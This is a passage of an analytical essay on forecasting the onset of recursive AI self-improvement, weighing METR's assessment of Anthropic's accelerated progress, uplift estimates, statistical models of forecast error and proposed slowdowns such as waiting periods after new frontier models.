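|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably 2027 | AI researchers alone are better than the best people alone | (b), as ability |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Early 2028 if the pace lasts | Research is about twice as fast | (a) |
| OpenAI | March 2028 (target) | Automated AI researcher | Close to (b) |
| Chan and colleagues | Mid-2028 | AI can do months-long projects | Towards (b), as ability |
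| Jack Clark | 60% by the end of 2028 | AI can build its own successor | (b), as ability |
| Kwa | About 2032 | 99% of research automated | (b) |

None of these forecasts directly dates onset (c), when progress would keep accelerating even with people and compute fixed. The title of Lifland and colleagues' November forecast places an intelligence explosion in 2027, but they date the arrival of AI researchers, which need not lead to one.

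### Widening the interval

The last step is to turn these dates into a probability distribution. Errors in the required level multiply with errors in the pace, so the interval should extend further on the late side. Five extra doublings add 18 months at the current pace, but 35 months if each takes seven months.

Suppose a forecaster takes onset (b) to mean that AI can do year-long research tasks, and considers three cases. In the first, METR's current pace continues and its tasks represent research fairly well, so onset comes in October 2028. In the second, the pace slows to seven-month doublings at the end of 2027, and onset comes in mid-2029. In the third, doublings take seven months from now on, and AI's time horizon on real research is shorter than on METR's tasks by Naam's factor of 33. AI then needs 11.3 doublings, which puts onset in mid-2033.

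With illustrative probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% for these cases, the chance of onset is 30% by the end of 2028 and 70% by the end of 2029. A fuller forecast would spread each case over a range of dates and include the possibility that the trend stops for decades, which none of the three cases covers. Reserving 10% for that possibility lowers the two chances to 27% and 63%.

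## Telling from measurements whether it has begun

A forecast that starts from today's pace depends on how much AI is already speeding up its own development. AI companies hold most of the data on this and publish little of it. But in the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR study its internal records, and the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts forward within days of reading the result.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

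METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

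METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

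METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help its competitors develop AI faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks METR is implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than what was published. It may, but METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

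*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The company therefore had a reason to want to appear fast-moving. METR's independence reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since Anthropic supplied the data.

### How firm the 1.9 figure is

The estimate depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other ways of analysing them gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case comparing it with them would hide some of its acceleration.

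*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the unusually large gain from Claude Mythos Preview, raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic tunes its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks. This would inflate Anthropic's scores compared with Epoch AI's independent ones.

The shape of the rise is also uncertain. If the chart includes only public models, it can plausibly be read as a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at the old rate. Mowshowitz argues that the internal models rule this out, but they don't rule out a jump combined with faster growth. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because a steeper slope keeps adding progress, while a jump might never recur.

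Internal models can also distort the dates, because a company may have a model for months before releasing it. Suppose the true rate is a steady 15 points a year, but the latest score comes from an internal model two months ahead of any public one, while the earlier scores come from public models. Scores would then appear to have risen 17.5 points in the last year, a false acceleration of 1.17 times. This kind of error could explain only a small part of the 1.9-times acceleration.

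Epoch AI guards against such problems by repeating its tests for acceleration on different sets of models, such as only those that set a record on release or only the main numbered releases. An acceleration that appears in every set is harder to dismiss.

METR's choice of baseline supports its finding. The baseline begins in March 2024, about when Epoch's index sped up by 90%, so it already includes most of the rise of reasoning models. Their arrival alone therefore can't explain the new doubling.

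### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic had already decided in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers how it manages dangerous capabilities, that a doubling in the pace of progress would be significant. Cotra (2026) summarises the policy's test in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI must plausibly be the reason. The company can also meet the test by expecting such a pace before observing it.

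In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

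METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the test for dramatic acceleration. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

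With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the true figure could be above or below two. The threshold may be useful for triggering safety measures, but it is a poor way to date onset because research at 1.97 times the old pace is practically the same as research at 2.03 times.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If each used to contribute five units of progress a year and compute still does, doubling the total from 10 to 20 requires 15 from algorithms, three times as much as before. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the earlier progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

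Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important, so algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the square root of their product. If experimental compute stays on trend, improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the human workforce is growing no faster than before, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that labour uplift reaches about ten after several months of this. That is equivalent to every researcher reading, thinking and talking ten times faster, as well as coding faster, which would achieve much more than hiring nine colleagues for each researcher.

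Anthropic's staff have reported a similar uplift of about 12, but this agreement is weak support. The figure comes from informal polls that employees answered with emoji reactions in a chat program (Tadepalli, 2026, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*), and METR treats it as very loose evidence.

Cotra's conclusions depend on these assumptions:

| Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|
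| Anthropic's overall progress has doubled | A true figure nearer 1.4, or gains only on well-specified tasks |
| Compute and staff have grown as before | Unusually fast growth in experimental compute |
| Labour and experimental compute matter equally | Experiments showing that one matters much more |
| Ideas get harder to find at the usual rate | AI finding easy improvements that people had missed |
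| Each gain in capability speeds up research again | A shortage of compute, or steeper diminishing returns |
| Better AI research soon leads to superintelligence | A need for data from fields outside AI research |

The estimate is very sensitive to the first two assumptions, because the method squares the speed-up in algorithms. The next table shows the labour uplift needed if algorithms supplied two-thirds of earlier progress. It leaves out Cotra's allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

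| Overall pace compared with before | Uplift needed with experimental compute on trend | Uplift needed with twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 1.7 times | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 1.4 times | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Tadepalli thinks it extremely likely that Anthropic's experimental compute has grown faster than its earlier trend. If AI made researchers much more productive, the company would want to give them more chips to test ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

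Tadepalli at first accepted that an uplift of seven could account for METR's results, but came to doubt it after working out that it would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than give up its best models. OpenAI gave its own researchers a similar choice, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3.

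That figure is probably too low for AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was itself useful. It also describes a different company. Still, asking people what they would give up is a better test than asking how many times more productive they are. Someone who has just finished a week's work in a day may honestly report a fivefold uplift without noticing how much of the month they spent on other things.

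Cotra then argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. To illustrate compounding, suppose the pace doubles again with every two years' worth of progress at the old rate, which is about as much as Anthropic made in the past year. The next doubling would take just under nine months and the one after that just over four. The coming year would bring 3.4 years' worth of progress, compared with two if the pace stopped rising. Under this equation, the pace would become infinite after 17 months.

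METR's data cover roughly one doubling of the pace, so they give little support for assuming another like it. It is also unclear whether 3.4 years' worth of progress would amount to superintelligence. Tadepalli notes that METR's evidence concerns only AI research, while people who expect superintelligence to take a long time often think the hard part is collecting data in other fields.

### Rival explanations and how to test them

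Several other changes could have made progress faster. The rapid growth in time horizons doesn't show the cause, because time horizons measure what models can do, not how developers improved them.

Larger models may explain part of the jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If so, training compute may have risen temporarily above its trend. METR is confident that training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but outsiders lack reliable compute figures for recent models. Comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute would show how much of the jump came from better methods.

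*METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent speed-up to another cause, the rapid growth of reinforcement learning. The test is whether the faster pace continues once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute.

Extra staff and experimental compute could have the same effect as extra AI labour. Total headcount is a poor measure of research staff, so Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish separate counts of researchers and engineers, along with spending on experiments. If these inputs grew no faster after October 2025 than before, they can't explain the change.

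Tuning to benchmarks is easier to test for from outside. Evaluators can write tasks the developer has never seen and check whether scores on them also rise faster. If the acceleration appears on Anthropic's index but not on independent tests, tuning is a likely cause.

If help from internal models were the main driver of progress, the companies with the best internal models should pull ahead. Yet Tadepalli observes that Google DeepMind has recently caught up on public benchmarks, despite apparently having weaker internal models. This is evidence against a large effect from AI help, but only indirect evidence, because DeepMind could have caught up by using more compute or by improving how it organises research.

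### Onset (a): whether AI is speeding up research

Onset (a), in the sense of labour uplift, has almost certainly happened. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondents said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. They estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. METR found some reasons to doubt the size of these gains.

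Output figures also suggest a large effect. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before 2025, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies an uplift of more than twofold, if the code is as good and as concise as before. For example, if coding counts for half of research output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

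Better measurement is hard. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Randomised trials should be more reliable, but METR (2026) found that developers now hold back some tasks in case the trial forbids them to use AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Trials therefore miss some of the tasks AI helps with most.

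Counting discoveries avoids relying on people's own estimates of their productivity. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. However, a rise could come from more people searching, and the records omit algorithms that companies keep secret. METR has also studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and separated the improvements made by people from those made by AI agents. This gives more direct evidence of AI's contribution, although a method that works on a small model may not help with a large one.

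It is less certain whether AI is accelerating progress as a whole, though at Anthropic it probably is. Even if the true overall speed-up is only 1.4, METR's 80% figure would mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.3 times as fast.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

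The two statements may be compatible, since AI could contribute a great deal to each model while overall progress only kept to its old trend because new ideas were getting harder to find. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on a measured index, while the later remark came with no estimate of the effect's size. Onset (a), meaning faster overall progress, has therefore probably happened at one leading company, but it is unclear whether it has happened across the industry.

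### Onset (b): how much of the research AI does

By Anthropic's own ratings, the share of its research work led by AI rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, when people still led almost three-quarters of the work. Two figures are a poor basis for predicting when the share will reach 90%. A straight line through them gives a date around September 2027, but if the odds that AI leads a given piece of work keep growing by the same factor each month, the date is January 2027.

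OpenAI measures how often its agents finish research tasks without help. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimates that they completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the agents would probably do worse on a random sample of research tasks.

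AI wrote most of DeepMind's code, but the company reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The share of AI-written code can therefore be a misleading measure of automation.

AI is also improving at the less routine parts of the job. Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, while Claude models from 2025 beat them half the time. Making good individual decisions is still easier than running a whole project, which also requires noticing when a decision is needed.

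Onset (b) has therefore not happened at any of the three companies. The evidence for this is much firmer than the evidence about acceleration, because all three companies report that people do or direct much of the work.

### Onset (c): a one-off speed-up or self-sustaining acceleration

A doubled pace can't show by itself whether the loop would keep accelerating with people and chips fixed. Cunningham and colleagues' test asks whether each gain in capability adds enough research effort to produce the next gain at least as quickly. It multiplies three numbers:

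returns to research effort × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency growth

Acceleration sustains itself if the result is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the returns to research effort, *r*, at 1 and the last number at about 6.5, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's index. With an *r* of 1, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort for acceleration to sustain itself, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

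Their estimate of 9% for the period since early 2025 comes from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. By the end of that period, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity uplift. Even if they had no uplift at the start, their productivity would have doubled only about once every eight points.

The newer reports of uplift are much larger, but they don't bring the loop closer to the threshold, because uplift and capability both grew faster than before. Staff reported a fourfold uplift in April 2026 and a twelvefold uplift in October. By dprkay's reading, METR's trend for Anthropic's index rises by 29 points a year, or about 14.5 points in those six months. If that index has the same scale as Epoch's, productivity doubled about once every nine points.

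That is only half as fast as the test requires if *r* is 1. If *r* is 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the test requires one doubling every 8.5 points, which the reported gains almost exactly match. However, staff may exaggerate their uplift, and research effort rises by less than labour uplift because it also depends on compute. Onset (c) has therefore probably not happened, though these figures are too uncertain to rule it out.

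To show whether recursive self-improvement has begun, companies would have to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI labour, and how fast each of these is growing. The gain from a more capable model is the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring it with a randomised trial, which could give some research teams the newest model and others its predecessor. If the models were one point apart on Epoch's index, the teams with the newer one would need to be about 15% more productive for self-improvement to have begun.

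A loop could also pass this test and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model development than others. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute by 45%, but even eliminating its compute use entirely would cut the total by only 50%. Companies could look for this pattern by recording which kinds of algorithm are improving fastest.

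METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. People who have seen the published evidence still disagree about what will follow. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

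The next year of data should help, because a one-off speed-up fades as ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI's help stopped growing today, while staff and compute kept to their old trends. If algorithms used to triple in efficiency every year and supplied half of all progress, then under Jones's equation with β = 1 the overall pace would fall from twice the old rate to 1.3 times after six months and 1.1 times after a year. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate, that would mean AI's help, or some other input, had kept growing. If it rose well above that with staff and compute on trend, onset (c) would become much more likely, although Ord's result means we still could not tell how far the acceleration would go.

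## Allowing for chance and for human decisions

Even if companies published everything they know about recursive self-improvement, nobody could work out exactly when it would begin. A forecast can go wrong in four ways, and more data helps with only some of them.

| Source of error | Example | What more data can do |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter uncertainty | Nobody knows whether *r* is 0.8 or 1.9 | Reduce it |
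| The wrong equation | Growth levels off when the equation has it accelerating | Reduce it, but only over the range already measured |
| Process randomness | A training run fails, or someone has a good idea a year early | Show how large it is, without removing it |
| Human choice | A government halts AI research | Very little |

Most of the calculations so far have dealt with parameter uncertainty. Tadepalli's simulations, for example, varied only the inputs to a fixed model. They did not allow for chance, or for people changing their minds about building the technology.

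### Random shocks to a steady trend

The simplest case is a technology with no feedback loop, whose cost falls at a steady average rate. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models this as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent. If an accident makes a product 10% more expensive than expected this year, its cost in the model then falls at the usual rate from that higher level and doesn't return to the earlier path.

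A forecaster takes the average change over the last *m* years and extends it *τ* years ahead. The expected squared error is:

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

*K* is the size of a typical yearly shock. The term *τ* comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The term *τ*²/*m* comes from misjudging the drift, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The fraction in front accounts for estimating *K* from the same short record. The square root of the result is the typical error, as a multiple of *K*.

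| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes on record | 16 yearly changes | Unlimited record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 4.5 |

When a forecast covers a longer period than the past record, error in the estimated drift adds more to the forecast error than future shocks do. Measuring more often helps much less than having a longer record, because the estimated drift depends only on the first and last points. Forecasts based on METR's faster trends have this problem because their records begin in 2023 or 2024.

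To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. Using only six years of costs at a time, they made about 6,400 forecasts of later costs in the records, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is that a year of unusually fast or slow improvement tends to be followed by another like it. Allowing for a correlation of about 0.45 between one year's shock and the next brought the formula into line with the results.

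Longer records also gave better forecasts, which suggests that the trends were fairly stable. But the test was somewhat easier than real forecasting, because a forecaster in the past would not have known which technologies would go on improving. Even among these 53 technologies, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at long horizons.

Some forecasters predict costs from cumulative production instead of time, on the theory that costs fall as manufacturers gain experience. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two methods mostly produce errors of similar size and in the same direction. Using production instead of time therefore does little to remove the randomness.

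Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks. If AI efficiency doubles every nine months, it is improving slightly faster than DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in their data. Extending their pattern to that speed gives a *K* of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. With seven years of data, a forecast two years ahead would typically be wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 4, equivalent to 12 to 18 months of progress. This is only a rough guide, since most of their data come from chemicals, energy and hardware, and the formula assumes that progress does not speed up further progress.

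### Shocks in a feedback loop

In a feedback loop, a setback also slows the research needed to recover from it. Its effect on dates is still easy to calculate. If the speed of progress depends only on the current level of *A*, a company that falls back to a lower level will follow the same curve as before, but later. The delay is the time it takes to regain the lost ground:

delay ≈ proportional size of the shock / growth rate

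Suppose a failed training run means that a company's AI needs a 20% rise in efficiency to reach the level it would otherwise have had. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, that rise takes 4.5 × log₂(1.2), or about 1.2 months. If growth is ten times faster, it takes about four days. The same calculation gives how far a lucky discovery brings the curve forward.

Early luck therefore matters far more than late luck. In Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If a random shock, typically of 20%, occurs during each of the first nine doublings, the date of the ninth is typically off by 1.8 months. The first three shocks account for 81% of the variance, or average squared error, in that date. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the later shocks would matter as much as the early ones, and the date would typically be off by 3.6 months.

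Errors in the level of AI on a given day can grow rapidly even when the error in timing stays small. If two companies follow Chan and colleagues' curve and one suffers the 20% setback in month three, it stays about 1.2 months behind, but the gap in efficiency grows from 1.2-fold to 3.7-fold by month 17 and 11-fold by month 18. A forecaster could therefore predict the timing of an explosion to within a few weeks and still be wrong by a factor of ten about what AI can do on a particular date.

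These shocks have a small effect compared with uncertainty about the parameters. Chance moves the ninth doubling by a month or two, while lowering λ − β from 0.39 to 0.1 delays tenfold growth from month 17 to month 60. The 20% shock size is an assumption, but shocks would have to be much larger to matter as much as the unknown exponents. Once the loop is driving progress, better measurements of those exponents would therefore improve forecasts more than a better model of chance.

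The rule for delays has two limits. First, if new chips and staff keep arriving on their old schedule during a setback, the company makes up some of the lost time. Second, some setbacks last a fixed amount of time, however fast the loop is running. If growth were ten times faster than today, a court order that stopped research for three months would prevent as much progress as 30 months would bring at today's pace.

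### Simulated histories of the world economy

Roodman, an economist then at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied a random model of accelerating growth to a much longer record. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In simplified form, the equation is:

growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shock

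*Y* is world output, *s* sets the strength of the feedback, and δ is a constant gain or loss. The exponent *B* measures how much faster the economy grows as it gets larger, and corresponds to *p* − 1 in the equation dA/dt = kA^p. Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, so *p* is about 1.55 and the simulated economy can reach infinity in finite time.

The model treats actual history as one of many that could have happened. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) shows 20 simulated histories that all start with the output of 10,000 BCE. In one, output explodes by 3000 BCE, perhaps because someone invented the wheel a thousand years sooner, while in others it has not exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion date is 1527. In simulations that start from 2019, the median is 2047, and an explosion is almost certain by the end of the century. The uncertainty shrinks from thousands of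 years to decades, as the rule for delays would suggest, because most of it came from the long period when growth was slow.

Roodman's median date of 2047 has a 95% interval of 16 years either way. This interval shows only how precisely the data determine the median, so it understates the spread of possible dates. Using different data can move the median by much more than 16 years.

| Data | Median year of explosion |
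|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE | 2047 |
| World output since 1 million BCE | 2041 |
| The same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

The model also fits some periods badly. When Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high given what came before, and in recent decades it has been unusually low. The model assumes that shocks are independent, which would make long runs of high or low values rare. Farmer and Lafond found a milder version of the same problem in the 53 technologies they studied.

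Roodman says the ranges include the randomness of history and errors in the model's parameters, but not errors in its structure. Structural errors can change the outcome completely. In another simulation, Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up. Growth accelerated as before, but then resources collapsed and output fell to zero. A reader who replied to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* gives a real example. Hyperbolic models of world population failed because richer people stopped having more children. The reader thinks models of early growth naturally fail this way.

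The 2047 date is a poor forecast of recursive self-improvement because it comes from data on farming, trade and industry, not AI research, though Roodman does regard AI as the most plausible cause of a huge rise in output. The method is more relevant than the date because it simulates chance and parameter uncertainty together. Applying it to AI would mean using years of data instead of millennia.

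### Waiting for breakthroughs

So far, we have treated chance as small disturbances to a curve. The timing of onset (b), when AI does most or all of the research, might instead depend on when particular discoveries are made, such as a way for AI to keep learning from experience.

Suppose recursive self-improvement needs *n* breakthroughs, one after another, and the next one always has the same chance of arriving in any given month. The standard deviation of the total wait, as a share of its average, is then 1/√*n*. That is 100% for one breakthrough, 50% for four and 20% for 25. The table shows the result when the average total wait is five years.

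| Breakthroughs needed | Standard deviation | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 6 months to 11.5 years |
| 4 | 2.5 years | 2.2 to 8.4 years |
| 25 | 1 year | 3.8 to 6.3 years |

The number of breakthroughs needed also determines how much warning there is. If 25 are needed, a forecaster can count how many have happened and update the forecast date. If only one is needed and it is equally likely to happen in any month, an expected wait of five years will still be five years after five years of failure.

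Real breakthroughs are unlikely to all take equally long on average. If one large breakthrough takes 2.5 years on average and 25 small ones together take another 2.5, the standard deviation is 2.5 years, almost all of it from the large one. Working on all the breakthroughs at once shortens the overall wait but makes it less predictable relative to its length, because the date depends on the last one to arrive. If each breakthrough has the same average wait, the standard deviation is 57% of the average overall wait for four breakthroughs and 33% for 25. A shared cause of delay, such as a chip shortage, would widen the spread further.

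There is some historical evidence on whether progress usually depends on a few large steps. The research group AI Impacts searched 37 technological trends for events that suddenly put a technology at least ten years ahead of its previous trend (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The group found ten clear jumps of more than 100 years of progress each, and five of between ten and 100 years. Another 48 events departed from a trend by at least ten years, but the trend was too unclear for the departure to mean much.

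Large jumps therefore happen, though most of the trends had no clear jump of a century or more. These counts probably overstate how common jumps are, because the group was looking for them. Grace also warns that much of the data is unreliable and that the results involve many judgements.

The individual cases are more informative than the counts. Nuclear weapons come closest to a single unpredictable breakthrough. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half as powerful as TNT, per kilogram, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They relied on a recently discovered physical process and on a chain reaction that works only with enough material.

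The telegraph cable under the Atlantic depended heavily on one person, Cyrus Field. The first working cable failed after about a month in 1858, and no other cable worked until 1866. Field seems to have led all five attempts, put in his own money, and formed new companies when others lost interest. Grace thinks his persistence may have brought fast communication across the Atlantic forward by years.

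Gradual progress in rockets led to a sudden jump in how fast a weapon could be delivered across the Atlantic. AI Impacts (2015) estimates that the jump, which came with intercontinental missiles, was equal to roughly 500 years of earlier progress. Anyone following the trends in rockets and planes could have predicted a jump once rockets had enough range, because rockets were improving faster than planes and an unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to go that far. Automated research could also arrive suddenly after gradual progress, once AI can do the last task that still needs people.

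Whether an event counts as a jump can also depend on the curve used to measure it. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against a straight line or an exponential, it was about 400 years early. But warships had been growing along a curve closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years.

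Recent AI progress looks more like many small steps than like the development of nuclear weapons, since time horizons have risen fairly steadily across dozens of models. But a narrow interval based on 25 equal breakthroughs would be hard to justify, because a single innovation can matter a great deal, as the rise of reasoning models suggests. A mixture of many small steps and one or two large ones seems more realistic, and the large ones would account for most of the uncertainty from chance.

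### Decisions that change the date

Shocks and breakthroughs are matters of luck, but people can also decide to slow the loop down. Anthropic's chief executive called for this in September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He argues that companies should slow down enough for safety research to keep up, and that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, then adds limits that companies in democratic countries agree on, and finally seeks a global agreement.

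OpenAI's chief executive also called for a slowdown (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). His colleague Jakub Pachocki had already written that he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, according to Sloan (2026, *Pacing consensus*). But Cheng (2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*) notes that other forces are still pushing for acceleration.

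Anthropic set the first concrete limits on 30 November. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to improve future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

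The effect of a wait depends on the loop's generation time. The table shows the largest possible effect, which would occur if the company made no progress during the wait.

| Wait after each new model | If a round takes 3 months | If a round takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15% longer | 47% longer |
| 60 days | 66% longer | 3 times as long |
| 90 days | Twice as long | 4 times as long |

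A 14-day wait will delay progress by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers such a wait far too short to matter. If six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off, as Häggström supposes, six waits would add a delay of 12 weeks at most.

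A wait would change the shape of the curve more if the loop became very fast. By Ord's theorem, progress can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, and a compulsory wait in every round would prevent that. Anthropic's rule would not prevent it, because the rule covers only new frontier models and the company could keep improving the software around an existing one. Ord lists stronger options, including a limit on how much capability may rise each month, compulsory pauses at set levels and bans on some kinds of self-improvement.

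One company's decision also has a limited effect on when the first explosion happens. If the leader is two months ahead and stops for six, a rival that continues would get there only two months later than the leader would have. Lifland (2026) makes a similar argument about countries in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating one. Amodei considers stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable.

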